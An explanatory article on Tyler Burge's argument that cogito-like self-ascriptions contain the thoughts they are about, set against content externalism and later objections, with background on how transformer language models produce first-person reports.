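# Self-verifying judgments about one's own thoughts, and whether language models' self-reports work the same way

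## Thoughts about the world, thoughts about thoughts, and how a language model produces a sentence about itself

People can usually say what they are thinking. Someone who thinks that water is a liquid can also judge "I am thinking that water is a liquid", and she seems to need no evidence about herself to get this right. A judgment or sentence in which a thinker attributes a state to itself is called a self-ascription. In 1988 the American philosopher Tyler Burge argued that certain self-ascriptions cannot pick out the wrong thought, because they contain the thought they are about. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write sentences of the same form about themselves. Whether anything like Burge's argument applies to those sentences depends on how a model produces them, which researchers have begun to study by looking inside the models.

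Burge was addressing a problem raised by his own theory of what thoughts are about, which seems, at first, to imply that a thinker cannot know her own thoughts.

### What the environment contributes to a thought

The content of a thought is what the thinker thinks, which in the example is that water is a liquid. In *Other Bodies*, Burge describes it as roughly "the conceptual aspect of what a person believes or thinks". Content externalism is the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's environment and history, not only on what is inside the thinker. Burge calls this view anti-individualism.

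The best-known argument for it was originally about words. Hilary Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, argues that two common assumptions cannot both be true. The first is that knowing the meaning of a word is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The second is that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of. Putnam imagines Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the liquid its inhabitants call "water" is not H2O but a compound with a long chemical formula, which he abbreviates to XYZ. Under normal conditions nobody can tell it from water. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry, an Earth speaker, Oscar, and his counterpart on Twin Earth may match in every feeling and every line of inner monologue. Yet Oscar's word "water" applies to H2O, and his twin's applies to XYZ. Their psychological states are the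 same but the extensions differ, so the psychological state cannot determine the extension.

Putnam argues that a speaker who points at a glass and says "this is water" means whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, and that it may take any amount of science to find out which liquids those are. An Earth speaker of 1750 who called XYZ "water" would therefore have been making a mistake that nobody could yet detect. Most of the argument's force rests on this reply to the objection that the word covered any watery liquid in 1750 and that chemists narrowed it later. Putnam also had an example that didn't involve chemistry. He could not tell an elm from a beech, and his ideas of the two were the same, yet when he said "elm" the word still applied to elms, because other speakers could tell the trees apart and he relied on them. In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, the longer version of the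 paper, Putnam (1975) concluded that meanings "just ain't in the head".

Tyler Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, extended the point from words to thoughts, using an example that doesn't require a second planet. A man has many ordinary beliefs about his arthritis, such as that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles, and that stiffening joints are a symptom. He also wrongly believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his leg.

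Burge then asks us to imagine a second version of the man's life. His physical history, including the words he hears and the pains he feels, is the same up to the moment he speaks to the doctor. The only difference is that doctors and dictionaries in his community also apply "arthritis" to various rheumatoid ailments outside the joints. The man therefore uses the word correctly. But Burge argues that he is not thinking about arthritis, since he has no word that means arthritis and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion. His belief is about some broader condition, for which philosophers use the made-up word "tharthritis". So the man's beliefs differ between the two versions even though he is physically the same in both.

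The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* explains the arthritis case and similar cases by the fact that people can think about a kind of thing without knowing everything about its nature, which leaves room for their surroundings to settle what they are thinking about. The article also says that few philosophers still denied externalism by the early twenty-first century, which overstates the agreement a little. T. Parent, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013), lists about a dozen authors who reject the thought experiments, and more who accept externalism for one kind of content but posit a second, "narrow" kind that the environment does not affect.

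### Why this makes self-knowledge look difficult

If externalism is true, part of what makes Oscar's thought a thought about water lies outside him. How can he know what he is thinking without investigating his surroundings? He would ordinarily claim to know it "from the armchair", which in this debate means without using the five senses.

The crudest form of the worry depends on the assumption that people can know what they think only if they first know the conditions that determine what they think. Burge and his critic Paul Boghossian both doubted this assumption, according to Parent's *Notes to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A person can know what a thing is without knowing anything about the conditions that make such knowledge possible.

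A better version depends on whether a person can tell two thoughts apart. The lecture notes *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* (2004) compare this to knowing whether one is standing to the left of a table. Nobody expects a person to find that out by introspection, because it depends on her surroundings. The difference between believing that one has arthritis and believing that one has tharthritis also lies in one's surroundings and doesn't change how anything feels, so it is unclear why introspection should reveal it. Philosophers strengthen the argument by supposing that someone moves Oscar to Twin Earth in his sleep. Over time, his word "water" and the thoughts he expresses with it come to be about XYZ, but he doesn't notice any change.

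A second argument, published by Michael McKinsey in 1991, starts by assuming that Oscar can know from the armchair, without investigating the world, that he is thinking about water. Suppose he also knows from the armchair that nobody can think about water unless water exists. He can then deduce that water exists, but it seems implausible that he could learn this without investigation. One common reply is that the second premise is not armchair knowledge, because a thinker on a dry planet could perhaps arrive at the concept by hypothesising the H2O molecule. Burge's 1988 paper came before this argument and addressed the first problem, of how a thinker picks out the right thought when she could not tell it from a similar one.

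### Orders, contents and attitudes

A first-order state is a thought or representation about the world, such as the thought that water is a liquid. A second-order judgment is a judgment about a first-order state, such as the judgment that one is thinking that water is a liquid. A second-order judgment can be true even when the first-order thought is false. For example, a person who thinks that glass is a liquid is wrong about glass but may be right that she is thinking it.

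"Thought" can mean several things here. In notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Parent distinguishes the content of a thought, the vehicle that carries it (the particular representation in a particular head), and the two taken together. If one person thinks this morning that water is a liquid and another thinks so tonight, their thoughts share a content but are separate occurrences. (Philosophers usually say "tokens", but that word has another use for language models.) The distinction matters because a second-order judgment might repeat the content of a first-order thought without containing that occurrence of the thought, much as a photocopy repeats the text of a letter without containing the original.

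An attitude is the way a thinker holds a content. One can believe that it will rain, hope that it will, or suppose it for the sake of argument, and the content is the same each time. David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that understanding an AI system requires knowing both its contents and its attitudes. A list of active concepts is not enough, because a system in which *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The full content is not enough either, because a system that believes that a war has occurred is very different from one that has the war as its goal. A self-ascription can therefore be wrong about the content or about the attitude. Someone who says "I believe the plan will work" may have the content right and the attitude wrong if she only hopes it will.

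Chalmers also distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given time, from dispositional ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. He suggests that in a neural network, the occurrent attitudes would be in the activations and the dispositional ones in the weights.

### From text to the next word

Training sets a neural network's weights, which are its adjustable numbers. Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe this process for an imaginary credit-scoring network in *Making AI Intelligible*. They hold that the content of AI systems needs an externalist explanation too. In their example, the network produces an output, a score measures how bad the output was, and a procedure changes the weights slightly to lower the score. These steps are repeated many times. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. The activations, which are the vectors (lists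 of numbers) that the network computes between input and output, change with each input.

Nearly all current language models are networks of a type called the transformer. Take the input "Water is a liquid. What are you thinking?" The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. From then on it keeps one running vector at every token position, known as the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper on which internal states a model can put into words, likens this vector to a shared memory for all the layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. In the usual design, if h(ℓ, t) is the vector at position t as it enters layer ℓ, then

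h(ℓ+1, t) = h(ℓ, t) + attention(ℓ, t) + feedforward(ℓ, t).

The vector starts out encoding little more than which token is at that position, and by the last layer one can read a prediction of the next token from it.

The feedforward part works on each position separately, while attention carries information from one position to another. The layer computes a "query" from the vector at the current position, and a "key" and a "value" from the vector at that position and each earlier one. It takes the dot product of the query with each key to measure how well they match, converts the results into proportions that add up to one, and adds the values together in those proportions. The sum goes into the current position's vector. Each layer does this many times in parallel with different weights, so one of these operations may bring in information from the subject of the sentence while another brings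 it in from the last punctuation mark.

Each position can draw on earlier positions but not on later ones. Less obviously, attention at any layer can read earlier positions only as they were when they entered that layer. This matters for self-reports because if the model computes something at an early position in layer 40, the first 40 layers at later positions can't use it, unless it affected which word the model wrote and they can recover it from that word.

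To choose the next token, the model multiplies the top vector at the last position by a fixed matrix, which yields a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The scores become probabilities by the rule

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)/T),

where T, the "temperature", controls how far the choice may stray from the favourite. The software draws one token accordingly, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. "I am thinking that water is a liquid" comes out over about eight such runs, and nothing in the procedure requires the end of the sentence to exist before the beginning.

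A model could write that sentence by imitating its training text, which is full of people telling each other what they think, and using attention to copy the words "water is a liquid" from a few tokens earlier in the prompt. We would therefore expect such a system to produce fluent first-person reports whether or not they have anything to do with its internal states.

This is why experimenters like to change the activations directly. They take a vector v for some concept, often the average activation on texts about the concept minus the average on other texts, and replace h(ℓ, t) with h(ℓ, t) + αv while the model runs, where α sets the strength. The remaining layers then run as usual on the result. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that a small change spreads to the top-layer vectors at the same position and every later one, roughly in proportion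 to its size, which shifts the scores for the words that follow. If the model names the concept when the prompt never mentions it, the model cannot have copied the name from the prompt. The method has the inherent limit Chalmers points to, because a vector for *water* supplies only a concept and not a complete thought, such as the thought that water is a liquid.

Such activations can reasonably be said to have content because some of them carry information about a feature, and the network uses that information in its behaviour. This is the core of the conditions that Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes as sufficient for representation. Others dispute that this is enough. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises the objection that a mapping between internal states and the world does not by itself show that a model represents the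 world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that theories that derive content from evolutionary history are hard to apply to a system that never evolved.

### Part or topic

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* draws a comparison with writing, where nobody can write "I am thinking that water is wet" without also writing "water is wet". A language model's report contains its subordinate clause in the same way, but so does the same sentence from a printer. Whether the report also contains the state it describes depends on the activations behind the words. Suppose the activations at some position represent water as a liquid, and the model then writes "I am representing that water is a liquid". The computation that produces this sentence may use that same representation, in which case the reported state is part of the report.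 Or the model may build the sentence from other materials, such as the wording of the prompt or patterns in its training text. The state is then only the report's topic, and the report could have failed to match it.

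## Burge's argument that a judgment about one's own thought contains that thought

The idea that a reported thought can be part of the report comes from *Individualism and Self-Knowledge*, which Burge published in the Journal of Philosophy in 1988. He started from Descartes's claim that nobody can be wrong in judging that she is thinking. Philosophers call this judgment "the cogito", after the Latin for "I think". Burge pointed out that the same is true of some longer judgments. His example is "I think (with this very thought) that writing requires concentration". Nobody can judge this without thinking that writing requires concentration. Such judgments are self-verifying, meaning that "making these judgements itself makes them true", as Burge puts it in a
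 passage quoted in *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'*. He calls these present-tense self-ascriptions cogito-like and holds that they give the thinker "basic self-knowledge".

Burge rejects a further conclusion that Descartes drew. Because Descartes could be sure of his thoughts while doubting that there were any physical objects, he concluded that the nature of a thought does not depend on physical objects. Burge replies that someone can be sure of what they are thinking without knowing what makes it that thought, much as they can know that it is Tuesday without knowing what makes a day a Tuesday. So he can accept Descartes's certainty and still be an externalist.

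### The argument in steps

For the example of water, with Putnam's Oscar as the thinker, the argument runs as follows.

1. What Oscar thinks, when he thinks that water is a liquid, depends partly on his environment and history. This is content externalism, which Burge takes for granted here.
2. To judge "I am thinking that water is a liquid", Oscar has to think that water is a liquid. He doesn't pick the thought out by a label or a description. He thinks it, and in the same act ascribes it to himself.
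3. That occurrence of the thought is therefore a part of his judgment.
4. Whatever outside conditions Oscar needs in order to think the thought are therefore in place whenever he makes the judgment. They cannot give one content to the thought he thinks and another to the thought he ascribes, because there is only one thought.
5. So Oscar cannot ascribe to himself a thought with a different content from the one he is thinking.
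6. Since he cannot make the judgment without thinking the thought, the judgment is also true.

Burge's argument depends almost entirely on the claim that Oscar ascribes the thought by thinking it. Burge says that getting the right thought is "simply a matter of thinking the thought in the relevant reflexive way". If Oscar instead judged "I am thinking the thought that my brother mentioned at breakfast", he would be picking out a thought by a description and could easily be wrong about which thought fits it.

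Burge writes that thoughts "necessarily depend on" a thinker's surroundings, without explaining what kind of necessity he means. That vagueness causes problems elsewhere, for instance in McKinsey's argument that Oscar could work out by reflection alone that water exists. It doesn't matter here because, however strong the dependence is, it applies to a single occurrence of a thought, which Oscar both thinks and ascribes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a later version of the argument in which Burge relies on the same point, that the conditions Oscar needs to think the thought are necessarily present when he ascribes it.

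Burge's argument concludes that the judgment's content matches the thought's content and that the thought exists. Both follow if the judgment contains the thought. Suppose instead that Oscar's judgment only redeployed his concepts of water and of liquid, without having the same occurrence of the thought as a part (Christopher Peacocke later defended an account along these lines). The contents would still match, because the concepts would get their content from the same surroundings, and Oscar's judgment would still concern water rather than some other liquid. But redeploying the concepts would not by itself ensure that he was having the first-order thought.

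A judgment can also be self-verifying without containing what it is about. "I exist" and "I am here now," which the lecture notes on basic self-knowledge offer for comparison, are true whenever someone judges them. But when a person in Leeds judges "I am here now," Leeds is not part of her judgment. Her judgment is guaranteed to be true because "here" refers to wherever she is.

### The same judgment on two planets

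Suppose that in 1750 Oscar and his counterpart on Twin Earth each sit beside a lake and judge "I am thinking that water is a liquid". The lake on Twin Earth contains XYZ, which philosophers often call "twater".

Oscar's first-order thought is that water is a liquid, and he judges that he is thinking that water is a liquid. His twin has never come across water, and his first-order thought is that twater is a liquid. He reports it with the same sentence as Oscar, but he means twater by "water" in the report too, so he judges that he is thinking that twater is a liquid. Both men are right about what they are thinking, although neither has done any chemistry to find out what the liquid he calls "water" is made of.

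To get this wrong, Oscar would have to think about water while ascribing to himself a thought about twater. He can't do this, because he has no concept of twater. A modern philosopher has both concepts, but she can't make the mistake either. Suppose she thinks that water is a liquid and then judges "I am thinking that twater is a liquid". In making that judgment she thinks that twater is a liquid, so the judgment is true.

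Oscar also wouldn't make the mistake if someone secretly moved him to Twin Earth. Whatever he means by "water" at a given moment, he must mean the same thing in the thought and in the report, because he uses the word only once.

Other people can be wrong about what Oscar is thinking, even when they use the same words he does. Suppose the twin observed Oscar from a distance and judged "He is thinking that water is a liquid". The twin would be ascribing to Oscar a thought about twater, which Oscar has never had.

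### Why looking is the wrong comparison

When someone looks at a barn and judges that it is a barn, the barn would be there whether or not she made the judgment. She could also have made the judgment without the barn, since a painted barn front on a film set might have fooled her. Burge says that perceptual judgments are in this way only contingently related to their objects. He adds that other people can see the barn as well as she can, but nobody else is in her position with respect to her own thoughts.

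Containment would explain both differences. Oscar cannot make his judgment without the thought it is about, because that thought is part of the judgment. Another person who ascribes the thought to Oscar has to think its content herself, but her thinking it is a separate event from Oscar's thought, which may or may not have occurred.

The person at the film set makes what Burge calls a brute error, a mistake that doesn't come from the person's own carelessness, malfunction or irrationality. *Individualism and Self-Knowledge* explains that such errors are possible because physical objects are what they are independently of how anyone perceives them. Oscar's thought is not independent of his judgment in that way.

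Burge also uses perception to support his doubt that people must know what determines their thoughts before they can know what they are thinking. To see that there is a barn in front of her, a person needs working eyes and ordinary light, and it helps if there are no painted barn fronts nearby. But she doesn't need to have established any of this. If she did, she could only do it by looking, and then she would have to check the conditions for that looking too. Burge calls it "a fundamental mistake" to require this for perceptual knowledge, and he sees no reason to require it for self-knowledge.

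This comparison shows less than it may seem to. Many philosophers think that a driver in a district full of painted barn fronts doesn't know he is looking at a barn, even if he has stopped in front of the only real one. Oscar, after his secret move, looks rather like that driver. *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* makes the related point that denying that people must be able to tell a thing from its lookalikes doesn't explain how they know their own thoughts. The explanation has to be that the judgment contains the thought it is about. The driver could easily have made a false judgment by stopping at the next field, but if Oscar had had a different thought, as he easily could have, he would have correctly ascribed that thought to himself. Whether being right in this way amounts to knowledge is a further question, and Boghossian argued that it does not.

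### Changing the verb, the tense and the description

Small changes to the sentence can remove the guarantee, even a change in meaning that leaves the words the same. "I am thinking that writing requires concentration" may mean only that the thought is in my mind, or it may mean that I hold the view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Burge later called judgments of the first kind "pure" cogito cases and those of the second kind "impure". A pure case cannot be false, but an impure one can, because someone can think the whole content and take herself to be endorsing it without committing herself to it. For example, a gambler may solemnly tell himself, several times a year, that he thinks the odds are against him, and still not be committed to that view.

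Burge nevertheless calls the impure cases self-verifying too, on the grounds that their normal use involves a thought that makes itself true. He calls the pure cases "infallible". Only the pure cases are self-verifying in the stricter sense of being true because someone makes the judgment.

"I believe that water is a liquid" is further from the original case, because most beliefs are dispositional and a single act of thinking doesn't create one. Consider a father who judges "I believe that my son is innocent" but quietly moves his savings out of the son's reach. He can't make this judgment without thinking that his son is innocent, and there is no danger that he has confused this content with another, but he may be wrong that his attitude toward it is belief. Some passing states don't fit the cogito pattern either, as Boghossian showed with the example of fear. Judging "I fear that the dog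 will bite" involves thinking that the dog will bite, but it needn't involve any fear.

In the weak sense of "thinking", the judgment "I am not thinking that water is a liquid" is false whenever someone makes it, because making it involves thinking that water is a liquid. The same containment guarantees that the positive judgment is true.

The judgment "I was thinking that water is a liquid" also contains the thought that water is a liquid, but the thinker has that thought now, as she makes the judgment, and this doesn't make it true that she had it yesterday. She may have forgotten what she was thinking. Externalism adds another way to be wrong. Suppose that Oscar, ten years after his move, recalls an afternoon from before it and judges "I was thinking that water is a liquid". If his word "water" now means twater, he ascribes a thought about twater to his younger self, who was thinking about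 water. As *Deference and Self-Knowledge* describes such cases, his present-tense judgments would be self-verifying throughout, but he could not tell whether last year's thought had the same content as today's. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* argues that this is no reason to give up externalism, because views that put content wholly inside the head have at least as much difficulty with such comparisons. That seems right, at least for ordinary, gradual changes in meaning. Someone's notion of what counts as "rich" may change over twenty years without her noticing, wherever its content comes from.

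In *Memory and Self-Knowledge* (1998) and later papers, Burge responds to the past-tense problem by arguing that a person can remember a thought without identifying it. When she reaches the fifth line of a proof and relies on the second, she doesn't look back and work out which thought she had. Memory keeps the content, and her warrant for it, available for further use. Burge calls this purely preservative memory. If Oscar's memory works like this, he can still use the old content after his move, and his judgment about that afternoon can be true. But its truth then depends on his memory having preserved that content, whereas the present-tense judgment requires no memory.

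The judgment "I am thinking what I thought a minute ago" is in the present tense, but it isn't guaranteed to be true. It picks out the earlier thought by a description without specifying its content, so it doesn't contain that thought, and a person can make the judgment without thinking it. She may have thought a minute ago that ice floats, for example, and have since forgotten it entirely.

### Davidson and Heil

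Two other philosophers argued at about the same time that externalism is compatible with self-knowledge, for reasons that overlap with Burge's. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), Donald Davidson said he thought the apparent conflict came from a picture of the mind as a theatre in which the self watches objects pass across a stage. On this picture, having a thought means having such an object in view, and the object's identity settles which thought it is. The thinker can then always be mistaken about her thought, because there will always be something about the object that she doesn't know. Davidson concluded that there are no such objects, and that people have beliefs and doubts without inspecting anything.

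Davidson compared thoughts to sunburn. A red patch of skin is sunburn only if the sun caused it, yet sunburn is still a condition of the skin. Likewise, a thought can be a state of the thinker even though what it is about depends on things elsewhere. A doctor who examines only the skin can't distinguish sunburn from an identical burn with another cause, which seems to favour the sceptic. Davidson answers that the thinker isn't in the doctor's position, because she doesn't find out what she thinks by examining herself.

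Davidson instead offers an account of speakers and their listeners, which he first gave in *First Person Authority* (1984). Suppose he says "Wagner died happy", and both he and his listener know that he holds this sentence true. To know what he believes, they also need to know what he means by it. The listener has to work this out from clues, and can get it wrong. Davidson can do no better than to say that his utterance is true if and only if Wagner died happy. He could be wrong about a particular word, but he could not be misapplying his words in general, because they get their meaning from what he regularly applies them to. For the same reason, if someone asks Oscar and his twin what they believe, both answer correctly and in the same words.

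According to Mark McCullagh, Davidson holds that a speaker knows what he is stating because he can specify the conditions under which it is true, while Burge holds that a thinker knows her thought because she thinks it in a self-ascriptive way. Davidson's account extends easily to beliefs, hopes and intentions, but it supports only a presumption that people are right about them, and he says that people are sometimes wrong. Burge's account gives certainty, but only about one thought and only while the thinker is thinking it.

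Davidson accepted that a thinker's causal history helps to fix what she thinks, but he denied that her community's usage does so in the way Burge claimed. If it did, he argued, anyone who only half understood a word would be confused about the beliefs she used it to express. He offered himself as an example, having believed until recently that arthritis had to involve calcium deposits. The containment argument suggests a reply. The patient who thinks that arthritis has spread to his thigh can judge "I am thinking that I have arthritis in my thigh", and the judgment uses the same half-understood concept as the thought, so he is right about which thought he is having. But he couldn't explain that thought very well, and Davidson wanted knowing one's own mind to include more than being right about which thought one is having.

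John Heil's *Privileged Access* (Mind, 1988) is closer to Burge. Heil in effect extended externalism to thoughts about thoughts. If a thinker's surroundings fix the content of her thoughts about water, they also fix the content of her thoughts about those thoughts, and she doesn't have to know what the surroundings are in either case. This could be true even if the two thoughts were separate states, since the same surroundings can fix the content of both. It therefore explains why the contents would agree, but something more, such as containment, is needed to show that the first-order thought must exist. The paper soon drew objections, including a reply in Mind titled *No access for the externalist* (1990).

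### Beliefs and the right to rely on one's judgments about them

People rarely make judgments like "I am hereby thinking that writing requires concentration". They more often want to know what they believe or intend, and the containment argument doesn't cover that. Burge never claimed it covered all self-knowledge, and *Our Entitlement to Self-Knowledge* (1996) gives a different argument for the rest.

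Burge's argument concerns what he calls critical reasoning, in which a person reasons and also thinks about her reasons as reasons. Suppose a woman plans to drive to the coast because she believes the bridge is open. She remembers that she read this in a month-old newspaper, decides that the newspaper is a poor reason for her belief, and stops relying on it. To do this, she had to judge that she believed the bridge was open and that the newspaper was why. If she had no right to rely on those judgments, her review could not have made her beliefs more reasonable. But such reviews do make people's beliefs more reasonable, so Burge concludes that she has a right to rely on her judgments about what she believes and why.

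He calls this right an entitlement and distinguishes it from a justification, which requires reasons. An entitlement is a warrant that a person can have without understanding it or even being able to think about it. A small child, for example, may be entitled to believe that there is a dog in the room because her eyesight is working properly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge classifies cogito-like judgments as justified, because they serve as reasons for themselves, and most other self-knowledge as a matter of entitlement. *Externalism and Authoritative Self-Knowledge* (1998) describes the entitlement as environmentally neutral. It doesn't depend on whether a person's surroundings help to determine the content of her thoughts, so Oscar and his twin have it equally.

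Burge wanted more than the kind of right people have to trust their eyes. *Burge on our privileged access to the external world* explains that, on his view, judgments about one's own attitudes can only play their part in critical reasoning if they are immune to brute error, which is error through no fault of one's own. The bridge example suggests why. If the woman finds that she believes something for a poor reason, she thereby has a reason to give that belief up, whereas finding the same fault in her neighbour's belief doesn't imply that she should change any of her own. Burge thinks this immediate connection would be missing if she knew her beliefs through a kind of inward looking, because she would then relate to them as an observer does to something observed, and could make brute errors about them.

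In *Reason and the First Person* (1998), Burge argued that nobody can fully understand this connection without the concept "I". The eighteenth-century writer Georg Lichtenberg had objected that Descartes was entitled to say only that there was thinking going on, as one might say that it is raining, and not that an "I" was doing it. Burge answers that fully understanding a reason includes understanding that it can call for an immediate change in someone's attitudes. An impersonal statement that a certain belief is unreasonable leaves open who has to act on it, whereas "I believe this, and it is unreasonable" identifies that person.

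Burge's immediacy concerns what a person has reason to do, not how many steps her brain takes. So the objection that any judgment about a belief involves many intermediate steps, each of which could fail, only partly applies to his view. Those steps do mean that a person can judge that she has a belief when she does not, and Burge accepts this. In work from 2011 he holds that such errors happen only when someone misuses a capacity or when it malfunctions, and that she then loses her warrant as well. But it is hard to say what counts as a malfunction without counting every error as one. If the father who moves his savings has a malfunctioning capacity for self-knowledge, the only sign of it may be that he is wrong about what he believes.

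## Objections to containment and the replies

Burge's argument depends on the claim that nobody can judge "I am thinking that water is a liquid" without thinking that water is a liquid. Some critics doubt this claim, or doubt that Burge has explained why it is true. Others accept it but deny that being right in this way amounts to knowledge, or object that it applies to very little of what people know about themselves.

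### What ties the judgment to the thought

Burge often writes his example as "I think (with this very thought) that writing requires concentration", where the bracketed phrase is meant to ensure that the judgment picks out the right thought. In *Infallibilism about Self-Knowledge*, Parent (2007) agreed that people cannot be wrong about what they are thinking but found Burge's defence lacking. He objected that "this very thought" refers to the judgment in which it occurs. At best, then, it explains why the judgment must be about itself, not why it must pick out the first-order thought that writing requires concentration. Similarly, if someone writes "This very envelope contains a letter from my aunt" on an envelope, the sentence is sure to refer to that envelope but is false if the envelope is empty.

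Parent's repair is to delete the phrase. As he explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Status of Self-Verifying Judgments*, the second-order judgment is plausibly compositional. It has parts, as a sentence has words and clauses, and one of them is the first-order thought. Anyone who makes the judgment therefore has the thought, and since the judgment claims only that the thought is occurring, it is true.

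So the objection corrects Burge's explanation but leaves his conclusion standing, though the conclusion now depends on an assumption about how thoughts are built. Parent's most exact statement of it uses the language of thought hypothesis, which holds that thinking consists in having sentence-like representations in one's head. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Parent's 2017 book, *Self-Reflection for the Opaque Mind*, sets out the argument in detail. In a shortened form, with "P" as the inner sentence that means that p, the argument runs as follows.

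1. A person thinks that p if and only if the inner sentence "P" occurs in her.
2. Whenever a longer inner sentence such as "I think that P" occurs in her, "P" occurs in her as well.
3. Suppose she thinks that she thinks that p. Then, by step 1, "I think that P" occurs in her.
4. So, by step 2, "P" occurs in her.
5. So, by step 1 again, she thinks that p.

"Thinking that p" here means having some attitude, at that moment, with the content that p. Parent says he can restate the argument without inner sentences, which helps him because not everyone accepts them. In *Content and Self-Knowledge*, Boghossian (1989) refused to assume a language of thought because he thought it would change the whole problem. If thoughts were inner sentences, their content would correlate with their form, which is internal to the thinker.

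The reviewer accepts step 2 but objects to step 1. Suppose a woman believes that John believes that Jane smokes. By step 2, the inner sentence "Jane smokes" occurs in her. But she may have no view, wish or doubt about whether Jane smokes. So an inner sentence can apparently occur inside a longer one without the person having any attitude toward it. Parent could answer that the woman at least entertains the idea that Jane smokes. The reviewer replies that entertaining a content is not an attitude, because a person has to entertain a content before she can take an attitude toward it.

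This matters more to Parent than to Burge. In what Burge calls the pure cases, "I am thinking that p" means only that the thought is in my mind, and entertaining the thought is enough to make that true, whatever name one gives to entertaining. The example does show that someone can have a contained thought without being committed to its truth.

### Whether a clause keeps its meaning inside "I am thinking that"

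Containment also seems to require that "water is a liquid" means the same after "I am thinking that" as it does on its own. The German logician Gottlob Frege gave a reason to doubt this. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but present it in different ways, which Frege called senses. Someone may think that the morning star is a planet without thinking that the evening star is, so swapping the names can turn a true report of her thought into a false one. Frege concluded that words inside such a report refer to their usual senses rather than to the things they usually refer to.

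Some of Frege's followers, including Burge, also accept a hierarchy of senses. They hold that an expression refers to a thing by way of a sense that presents that thing. If a clause inside a report refers to its usual sense, it must therefore have a second sense that presents the usual one. A report of a report would need a third, and so on. Aaron Zimmerman argued in 2006 that this hierarchy is hard to reconcile with Burge's own insight about self-verifying judgments.

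Let S be the usual sense of "water is a liquid", which for Frege is the thought that water is a liquid. We can analyse the judgment "I am thinking that water is a liquid" in two ways.

- **Without a shift in sense.** The clause expresses S, as it would on its own. What Oscar judges is made up of the senses of "I" and "am thinking" together with S. He can't judge this without thinking S, so the judgment contains the thought it is about.
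- **With the hierarchy.** The clause refers to S but expresses a different sense, S′, which presents S. What Oscar judges is made up of the senses of "I" and "am thinking" together with S′. The judgment is about S, but S is not a part of it, any more than Paris is a part of a thought about the capital of France.

On the second analysis, Oscar's judgment starts to look like one about "the thought that my brother mentioned at breakfast", a phrase that refers to a thought without containing it. Parent's inner sentences don't solve this problem. "P" would still occur inside "I think that P", but if it has a different sense there, its occurrence no longer amounts to thinking that p. Similarly, the word "Everest" occurs in "the Everest Hotel", but a guest can think about the hotel without thinking about the mountain.

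A defender of containment could give up senses. On the Russellian view, the content of a thought is made up of the things and properties it is about, and a clause contributes the same ones wherever it appears. Zimmerman holds that containment follows from this view together with some fairly uncontroversial assumptions. But the defender would then have to say that anyone who thinks that the morning star is a planet also thinks that the evening star is. Alternatively, the defender could keep senses and let a clause inside a report both refer to its usual sense and express it. Containment follows from this too, but Zimmerman thinks there are compelling arguments against this option. The hierarchy also has critics, and one complaint is that the crucial step in Burge's argument for it already assumes it.

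Zimmerman concludes that the hierarchy doesn't entail containment, which is a weaker claim than that it rules out self-verification. Someone who accepts the hierarchy could add that S′ presents S by spelling it out rather than describing it, so nobody can grasp S′ without thinking S. Oscar's judgment would then still be certain to be true, but the certainty would come from what it takes to grasp S′, and the thought would no longer be part of what he judges. Burge, who accepts the hierarchy, seems to need an addition like this.

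### The right content with the wrong attitude

Sven Bernecker objected in 1996 that even if the judgment contains the thought, this only explains how a person knows that what she believes is p. It doesn't explain how she knows that she believes p rather than doubts it. André Gallois and Sanford Goldberg also argued against Burge's thesis.

Kraay (2002), in *Externalism, Memory, and Self-Knowledge*, considers a reply on Burge's behalf. When someone judges "I doubt that arugula is tasty", the doubt is part of what she judges, so perhaps the judgment guarantees the doubt in the same way as it guarantees the content. Kraay answers that this commits the fallacy of composition, because what is true of one part of a thought, its content, need not be true of the whole. To make this judgment, she has to entertain the thought that arugula is tasty, but she only has to apply the concept of doubt to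 herself, which she can do while being sure that arugula is tasty.

In 2002, Sarah Sawyer defended Burge against the supposed counterexamples, arguing that his critics had misunderstood his thesis. On her reading, the thesis is that certain self-ascriptions verify themselves because of their self-referential form. It doesn't cover judgments of the form "I doubt that p", so a false one is not a counterexample. This reply rescues the thesis but doesn't answer Bernecker's question of how people know their attitudes.

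In 1998 Bernecker himself used the gap to answer Boghossian, who had complained that if self-knowledge needs no evidence, it is hard to see how people can ever get it wrong. Bernecker replied that they can be wrong about their attitudes, and he dismissed privileged access to attitudes as one of "the Cartesian superstitions". Kraay compares this to becoming a sceptic because one argument against scepticism has failed. He points out that Bernecker could simply have answered that Burge claimed infallibility only for a narrow class of judgments, which leaves plenty of room for error elsewhere.

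People may be able to take up a few attitudes by ascribing them to themselves, much as someone makes a promise by saying "I promise". Borgoni (2018), in *Basic self-knowledge and transparency*, counts "I [hereby] intend to go to the opera tonight" as a cogito-like judgment, along with "I [hereby] judge" followed by a claim about the latitude of Los Angeles. As Boghossian observed, nobody can take up fear or sudden desire this way.

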